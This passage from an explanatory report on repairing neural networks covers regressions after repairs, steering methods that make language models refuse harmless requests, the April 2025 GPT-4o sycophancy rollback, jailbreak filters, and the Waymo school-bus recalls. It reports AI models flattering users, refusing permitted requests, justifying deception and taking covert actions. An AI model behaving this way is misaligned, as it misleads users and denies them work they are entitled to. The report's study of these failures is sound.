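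To assess fairness, the researchers measured how differently a network treated two groups of images, such as faces of people of different races. 3M-DNN, a method that looks for the smallest sufficient change to a layer, caused the largest relative change. It increased the gap by 44%, but only from about 0.020 to 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. INNER reduced the gap to 0.013. Most methods had little effect, and You and colleagues conclude that repairs generally preserve fairness.

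No method was in the top group on every measure, and improving one measure could worsen another. On a set of colour and black-and-white photographs, for instance, INNER narrowed the fairness gap by about 8% but changed the model's answers from right to wrong on 9.6% of the test cases.

### Harmless requests close to a repaired failure

General tests can miss damage that is concentrated around the correction. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) looked for such damage in language models that developers had corrected to refuse harmful requests. They began with 27,870 prompts from public collections and ran the usable ones on eight open models. They then selected 400 cases, 50 per model, in which the model had given practical help with something clearly harmful.

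The researchers then had another language model write 29 variations on each request. Nineteen, such as paraphrases, translations and misspelled versions, were still harmful, and a corrected model should refuse them. Of the ten harmless variations, five kept the form of the original request and five reused its alarming words. If the original request asked for five ways to silence a pistol with household materials, one harmless variation might ask for five ways to silence a squeaky door, and another might ask when the pistol was invented.

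Canesse and colleagues tested four correction methods on four of the models. The methods don't change any weights. While the model is running, they add a direction to its internal signals that makes refusal more likely. AST adds it for every request. CAST adds it only when the signals resemble those for harmful requests. AlphaSteer calculates the addition from the request itself and tries to make it zero for harmless ones. The table gives some of the results, with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as the measure of overall damage:

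| Model and method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless variations not refused | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAST | 31.2% → 81.5% | 97.1% → 70.8% | −0.07 points |
| Gemma 3 4B, CAST | 18.2% → 58.5% | 98.8% → 76.8% | −0.52 points |
| Gemma 3 4B, AST | 18.2% → 87.1% | 98.8% → 28.4% | −17.20 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, AlphaSteer | 40.1% → 92.5% | 98.6% → 94.2% | −4.88 points |
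| Mistral 7B, AlphaSteer | 32.2% → 73.2% | 99.2% → 95.8% | −10.29 points |

CAST made the first model refuse at least 27% of the harmless variations it had previously answered, but someone who checked the model only with MMLU would conclude that CAST had done no harm. In the last row, AlphaSteer caused few new refusals on Mistral but lowered its general score by more than ten points, which testing only near the failure would miss.

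AlphaSteer made Llama refuse harmless requests mainly because they had the same form as harmful ones, while CAST made Gemma refuse them more often because of their words than their form. A developer would need to vary both the form and the words of test requests to find both problems.

These results come mostly from small open models, although the researchers found a similar conflict in Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion weights. The test also counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a useless one, so it could underestimate the damage to harmless requests.

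### Regressions from written instructions

A change to written instructions can cause regressions too. Before starting a task, many agents read a "skill", a document that explains how to do that kind of work. In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models to propose edits to an agent's skill based on records of its successes and failures, without changing the agent's weights.

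When Ni and colleagues added edits one at a time, choosing the best remaining edit in each round, the agent's results improved for a few rounds and then mostly levelled off. Some later edits only repeated earlier advice. Others fixed failures on some tasks but made the agent fail tasks it had previously done correctly, which they call "patch-irrelevant regression". They found that merging all the proposed edits into the document at once worked better.

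Their main experiments contain larger examples of the same problem. Anthropic's published instructions for spreadsheets raised a large Qwen model's pass rate from 27.7% to 48.3%, but lowered a smaller Qwen model's from 19.0% to 9.7%. Edits that the large model derived from its own successes improved its spreadsheet results by another 18 points, but lowered its score on questions about Wikipedia tables by about 10 points. This drop wasn't typical, since most of the other edited skills helped on both kinds of task, but a test on spreadsheets alone would not have revealed it.

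Instructions are much easier to read than weights, and a reviewer can see which sentence someone added. But the model reads the whole document for every task. An instruction to recalculate formulas may change how it handles a table that has none, and nobody can tell from the sentence how a particular model will respond.

### Keeping the correction small

Since larger changes tend to break more, a developer can limit how far the weights move. The usual method for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In place of a free change to a grid of weights W, the developer trains two thin grids, B and A, and uses

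```
W_new = W + s * B * A
```

where s is a fixed scale. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a free change would set 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B and A contain 262,144 numbers between them, or 1.6% as many. The change can respond to only 32 directions in the incoming signals. Most inputs have some component in those directions, so this reduces interference without ruling it out.

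Sandha and colleagues at Abacus.AI wanted to correct an open NVIDIA coding model with 120 billion weights, so they combined LoRA with a restriction on which tokens the model learns from. The model could often solve a task but failed through small missteps, such as repeating a command that had already failed or announcing too early that it had finished. Their training data came from 1,590 successful sessions by a stronger model.

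In ordinary fine-tuning, the model would have learned to imitate the stronger model's reasoning as well as its commands. Sandha and colleagues trained it to imitate only the actions, which made up less than 6% of the tokens. For the reasoning tokens they used a penalty on drift. For a single session, the loss is

```
loss = - average log-probability of the action tokens
       + β * (exp(R) - R - 1)
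```

R is the average difference between each reasoning token's log-probability in the original model and in the new one. The penalty is zero when R is zero and grows as R moves away from zero in either direction. Because R is an average, the penalty doesn't prevent changes to individual tokens that cancel out.

Computers store released weights with limited precision, so rounding can erase much of a very small update. The typical change here was only 1.5% of one rounding step, and rounding the finished weights removed about two thirds of the update by size, or 93% in a more compressed version of the model. The researchers therefore rounded at every training step, so that the loss always reflected the weights they would release. In the full-precision version, fewer than 3% of the weights they had chosen to adapt ended up different.

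That version scored 69.1% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. NVIDIA reported 60.7% for the original, but Sandha and colleagues measured 63.3% when they ran it themselves, so 5.8 points is a fairer estimate of the gain. A model they trained on the same data without rounding during training scored 63.5%, almost the same as the original. On six tests of other abilities, neither released version lost more than 0.8 points, but the compressed version lost 3.1 points in the research category of another benchmark, LiveBench.

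The company tested its own models, and it used part of Terminal-Bench to choose which saved copy of the full-precision model to release. It chose the compressed version without looking at test scores, and that version gained only 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench. The results are good evidence that a small update can preserve average scores in other areas. They don't establish that it preserves individual answers, because averages, like accuracy, can hide regressions.

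A developer can also try to preserve individual correct answers. One method adds a penalty during training when the new network departs from the old one on cases the old one got right. Another averages the confidence of the old and new networks. You et al. tried averaging and four similar methods on five repaired networks. They present a face classifier repaired with Apricot as a typical example. Regressions, the fairness gap and successful attacks all decreased, while accuracy stayed fairly high.

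Averaging can also undo part of the correction. If the old classifier gives a lorry a 90% probability of being a bus, and the new one gives it a 70% probability of being a lorry, "bus" still has the higher average. The developer also has to run both networks on every photograph.

### Automated search for side effects

All these tests need somebody to decide in advance what might have changed. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a tool that looks for differences between an old and a new model without such a list. It works as follows:

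1. It sorts a large collection of prompts into groups of related ones and has both models answer every prompt.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a description of how the two models differ.
3. Another language model receives the description and answers to other prompts in the group, without knowing which model wrote them. It scores how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other.
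4. The tool keeps the description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance would, after a correction for the number of descriptions it tests.
5. It summarises the differences that recur across groups.

As a check, Pope and colleagues gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personalities and compared it with the same model without those instructions. In every run, at least one description identified the personality correctly, even though the prompts were about other traits.

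They then examined Llama 3 8B after ten edits with ROME, the formula that changes a single fact. The model's answers to a standard set of yes-or-no questions about personality and values had barely changed. But in longer answers on the same subjects, the tool confirmed an average of 41 of 135 proposed differences between the models. On prompts about people and other topics, it confirmed about 37 of 50. The edited model kept bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, which probably explains part of this. The model was also more willing to justify harm and deception.

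The differences were modest. Given one answer from each model, the judge told them apart about 63% to 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment used a small, older model and an early editing method, so newer methods may do less damage.

The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Pope and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, the tool confirmed none of the 135 proposed differences. On prompts about people and other topics, it confirmed an average of ten out of 50, and the model often left blanks or got facts wrong. A developer who used only the personality and values prompts would have missed these differences. The tool also looks at typical answers, so it can easily miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

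### What a passed test suite leaves open

Suppose a corrected network still gives the right answer on 1,000 previously correct cases chosen at random from real use. If the correction had broken 0.3% of all such cases, the network would pass all 1,000 only about 5% of the time, because 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, a service that had been giving ten million right answers a day would now get 30,000 of them wrong.

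The evidence is much weaker for smaller groups. If only 50 of the 1,000 cases are foggy photographs, passing all 50 is still compatible with a regression rate of almost 6% in fog. The developer needs more cases from the conditions that matter most, including those closest to the correction.

Language models can also answer the same request differently each time, which complicates testing. If the new model gets a request wrong 10% of the time, it will pass a single test 90% of the time. It would have to pass 29 times in a row before the developer could rule out a 10% failure rate with 95% confidence.

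The same calculations apply to written software when nobody can see the code. But a programmer who reads `largest` can see that every list goes through the same loop, so passing a test in which the highest reading comes last is evidence about lists of every length. With a network, unless someone has proved a property for a defined range of inputs, a passed test is evidence only about similar inputs, and the developer has to judge which inputs are similar enough. In *PatchBench*, a harmless question could fail because it shared a word with a dangerous one.

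A random sample also represents only the period it came from. If drivers start using the classifier in a country with different lorries, or chatbot users start asking for longer tasks, the old results no longer give a reliable estimate. The developer then has to collect new cases and run both versions on them.

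## Choosing a correction: time, cost and approval

A developer who finds a serious failure in a released model can't wait for a new training run and weeks of testing before responding. The developer usually takes a quick measure first that doesn't change the weights, then makes a lasting correction later. OpenAI did this in the spring of 2025, after an update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users.

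### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI usually tests such changes separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates the result.

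Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

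Before the release, stored tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed that impression against the favourable results and chose to release the model.

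The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test whether or not its answers were good for them.

OpenAI started rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend, staff monitored early use and read users' reports. The model was flattering people, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

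After completing the rollback, OpenAI published a first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it was still testing further fixes. It planned to change its training and system prompts, and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction than to their immediate reactions.

The fuller account followed on 2 May and dealt mainly with testing. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was its testers' impressions. It also planned an optional trial phase for some releases and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

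### Stopgaps and corrections

A correction removes a fault from the version that stays in use, while a stopgap only limits the harm the fault does. The Sunday night prompt was a stopgap, since it counteracted the tendency to flatter without removing it from the weights.

The rollback did more, because it took the faulty weights out of service. But it also removed any improvements the update had made, and it didn't change the training that had produced the flattery. If OpenAI had trained its next version with the same rewards, the flattery would probably have returned.

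OpenAI released a correction made in training with GPT-5 in August 2025, about 14 weeks after the rollback. It had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. The company reported that, on prompts designed to bring out flattery, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with the latest GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. GPT-5 was a new model with many other changes, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the correction, and the correction alone might have taken less time.

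The great advantage of rollback over the other options is that nobody has to know what caused the fault. Suppose an update combines ten changes. Looking for the cause by leaving out each change in turn would take ten training runs, and the developer still might not find it if two of the changes can each produce the fault on their own. Restoring the old version removes all ten changes at once.

### What a developer can do without touching the weights

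A rollback works only if the earlier version didn't have the fault. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins had grown over several models, so the previous model had it too. The old version must also still work with any programs that now depend on the new one.

Prompt instructions are the fastest option for a language model, because they take effect with the next message. They are also cheap and easy to withdraw. But the developer can't be sure that the model will follow them in every conversation, and an instruction that discourages flattery may make the model colder towards someone who needs encouragement. An instruction was good enough for the goblins, but it would be a poor way to deal with a model that gives dangerous advice. Most image classifiers have no prompt, so their developers don't have this option.

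Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs or outputs and block or redirect some of them. A filter for the fog classifier could measure the contrast of each photograph and send the murkiest ones to a person. This would stop people from relying on the classifier's guesses about those photographs, but it wouldn't make the classifier better in fog.

Filters for language models are often trained networks themselves. In early 2025, Anthropic tested filters called constitutional classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computation needed to run the system by 23.7%. These are good results, but the filters were looking for a fairly definite kind of content. Sycophancy would be much harder to filter, since "your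 plan is excellent" may be flattery or the truth, depending on the plan.

A developer can also restrict who uses a system, or where. Waymo stopped or limited driving on freeways in 2026 after its cars had trouble around construction zones. According to the recall report published by the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026), the restrictions were to last until the company had found and addressed the causes. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

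That correction may not have been enough. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways because Waymo cars had entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company then stopped freeway driving across the United States and filed a recall over closed lanes while it was still working on the remedy. A restriction like this loses the company business, but it is dependable because a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed lane there.

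Withholding a release is the most complete restriction, and OpenAI later wished it had withheld the April update. It is also the easiest restriction to overuse, because testers nearly always have some complaint, and a company that stopped for all of them would release nothing. Developers can also restrict a model during training. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models without internet access, which limits what a model can do while developers are still correcting its behaviour.

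### What practitioners say they do

Researchers have published dozens of methods for repairing networks, but the people who maintain them seem to use few of these methods. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 practitioners from industry and public organisations, all with at least three years' experience. Each had to examine an imaginary image recognition model and decide whether to release it or fix it first.

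The practitioners worked in very different ways and had no standard for deciding when a model was good enough. They often needed help from colleagues in other roles. They could find and correct some faults but overlooked others. They generally didn't use tools from research, and most didn't know the research existed. Balayn and colleagues also question whether the usual aim of that research, higher accuracy, matches what practitioners want. A developer who needs a classifier to stop confusing two particular labels may have little use for a method that raises average accuracy by half a point.

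Zohra and Johnson (2025) provide some detail on daily work in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*. They received 228 replies to a survey advertised online, removed invalid ones and used further questions to find people with real experience of debugging networks. They had interviewed four by the time they published. All four were academic researchers, though one had also worked on networks in industry, so their answers are examples and can't show what is common.

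The interviewee with industry experience had a model that did badly on names associated with one ethnic group, so they looked for more datasets with many such names and retrained the model. They had also written scripts that record every failure in a table. Other interviewees printed intermediate values, checked by hand that arrays had the right shape, or asked ChatGPT to write code for investigating a problem.

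The interviewees used commercial tools that chart how training progresses. Zohra and Johnson conclude that such tools can reveal a problem but often don't help anyone understand its cause. One interviewee found the documentation for a testing tool full of jargon, and another said that tutorials explain how to build a model but never what might go wrong.

They also had doubts about a single tool that would test, debug and repair a network. One thought it would be hard to maintain as data and tasks changed. Another pointed out that the more such a tool does, the more assumptions it must make, and that it becomes much less useful once one of those assumptions fails.

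Practitioners neglect these methods partly because they lack information about them, which better teaching could fix. But they also fear that a repair will damage something else, and the comparison by You and colleagues gives them good reason to. Ignoring most of these methods and collecting more data is probably sensible.

### When a regulator must approve the change

In some fields, a developer may need a regulator's approval before releasing a corrected network. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software that reads scans, before companies may sell them. If a company then changes the software in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. The FDA aims to decide the most common type of application within 90 days, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions, so a correction that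 took a week to train could wait months for approval.

A law passed in December 2022 lets companies get certain changes approved in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance from December 2024 describes three parts. Take a network that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays and does poorly on images from a new brand of scanner:

1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. In this case, the company will retrain the network with images from the new scanner.
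2. The modification protocol explains how the company will make and test each change. It covers where the new images come from, how the company keeps test images separate from training images, and what results the new version must achieve. For example, the new version might have to find at least 92% of pneumonia cases on the new scanner and do no worse than before on the old ones.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how several changes might affect each other.

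If the FDA approves a device together with the company's plan for retraining its neural network, the company can release a retrained version without another application, provided it passes the tests agreed in the plan. This suits retraining because nobody can check new weights by reading them. The FDA instead approves the tests before anyone knows the results, so the company can't switch afterwards to tests that make the network look better.

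However, a plan covers only changes that the company foresaw, and the device must keep its intended use. A plan written for GPT-4o in early 2025 would probably not have included a correction for sycophancy. Rollback has an advantage here too, because a company generally doesn't need to reapply for a change that only returns the device to its approved specification.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

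US rules let manufacturers certify their own road vehicles and change the software without prior approval. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate afterwards and require a recall. For driverless taxis, a recall can consist of a formal defect report and a software update, with no car going to a garage.

In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and wait until it has finished loading. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October 2025.

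Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In a release dated 20 August, the company changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this problem before the change. The failure came from a combination of parts, as did the resets on Mars Pathfinder.

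The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. The recall report followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had by then been running the new software for at least three weeks.

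The updated software no longer prioritises clearing the way for other vehicles over staying still for a school bus. The update also makes other improvements to how the cars behave around these buses. The report doesn't specify whether Waymo changed written rules, a trained network or both. It describes a change to the decision to move off, not to the prediction that triggered it. Changing the decision could be better because it covers wrong predictions of every kind, but it can help only when the software has recognised the bus and its signals.

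Waymo reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour, the last on 14 November, before the installation was complete. In a letter of 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of cars passing buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after 5 November, by which time Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the correction, since some of the cars may not have had it yet.

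The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, a stopgap like the later freeway restrictions. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the company refused, and that its cars had improperly passed school buses at least two dozen times by January, including at least four times after the update. According to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, one of the later cases happened on 19 December, a month after every car had the new software.

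NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the best-documented case, from 12 January 2026. A self-driving car stopped correctly for a bus on the other side of the road. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers made the same error. But a rule against moving off near a school bus with active signals couldn't help once the assistant had told the car there wasn't one.

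So the November correction may have removed the fault that Waymo described, while other faults kept causing the same kind of failure. The count in Austin rose by about five between 20 November and late January, slower than 1.5 a week even allowing for the school holidays. That fits Waymo's claim of a material improvement, but the comparison is rough because nobody has published how many school buses the cars met in each period.

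In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. Failures therefore continued, but the cars didn't necessarily get worse, since the period after the update was much longer than the period before it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the inquiry will also look for the causes of the later incidents, which Waymo's recall report couldn't have covered.

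The FDA's approach would have required Waymo to state in advance what test the correction had to pass. It might also have kept the faulty software on the road longer while officials reviewed the application. A quick release with close monitoring seems reasonable when the old version is clearly dangerous, provided the company accepts restrictions until the monitoring shows that the correction works.

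### Six kinds of correction compared

In the table, delay is the time until users get the corrected system, and reach is how much of the unwanted behaviour the correction removes. The figures come from single cases or from experiments on very different systems, so they give a sense of scale but aren't a sound basis for ranking the methods. "(J)" marks a judgement based on the evidence in general rather than a measurement.

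| Correction | Delay | Cost | Reach | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code patch | Under 18 hours to find the Pathfinder fault and a likely fix, then weeks of checking and sending (J) | Mostly engineers' time (J) | Every input that runs the changed code (J) | People can read the change, but 14.8% to 24.4% of sampled operating system fixes were wrong |
| Rollback | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | Low, but users lose the update's improvements (J) | Only faults that the update introduced | High, because the old version has already been in use (J) |
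| Prompt or filter | Hours for the GPT-4o prompt; weeks for a new trained filter (J) | Very low for a prompt (J); 23.7% more computation for Anthropic's filters | Successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% with the filters | Low for a prompt, moderate for a well-tested filter (J) |
| Weight edit | 2.7 seconds to compute an ASTRA repair, plus testing | Low to compute, high to test properly (J) | Edits to selected neurons corrected 7.3% of image classifiers' failures on average | A proof for defined inputs in small networks; otherwise tests only |
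| Retraining on failures | Days to months (J) | Collecting and labelling data, plus computation (J) | Methods that change the whole network, mostly by retraining, corrected 14.8% of failures on average | Tests only; the same methods broke 1.94% of test cases |
| Changed learning procedure | About 14 weeks from the GPT-4o rollback to GPT-5 | The highest if it needs a full training run (J) | Covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% | Tests only, and side effects can appear anywhere (J) |
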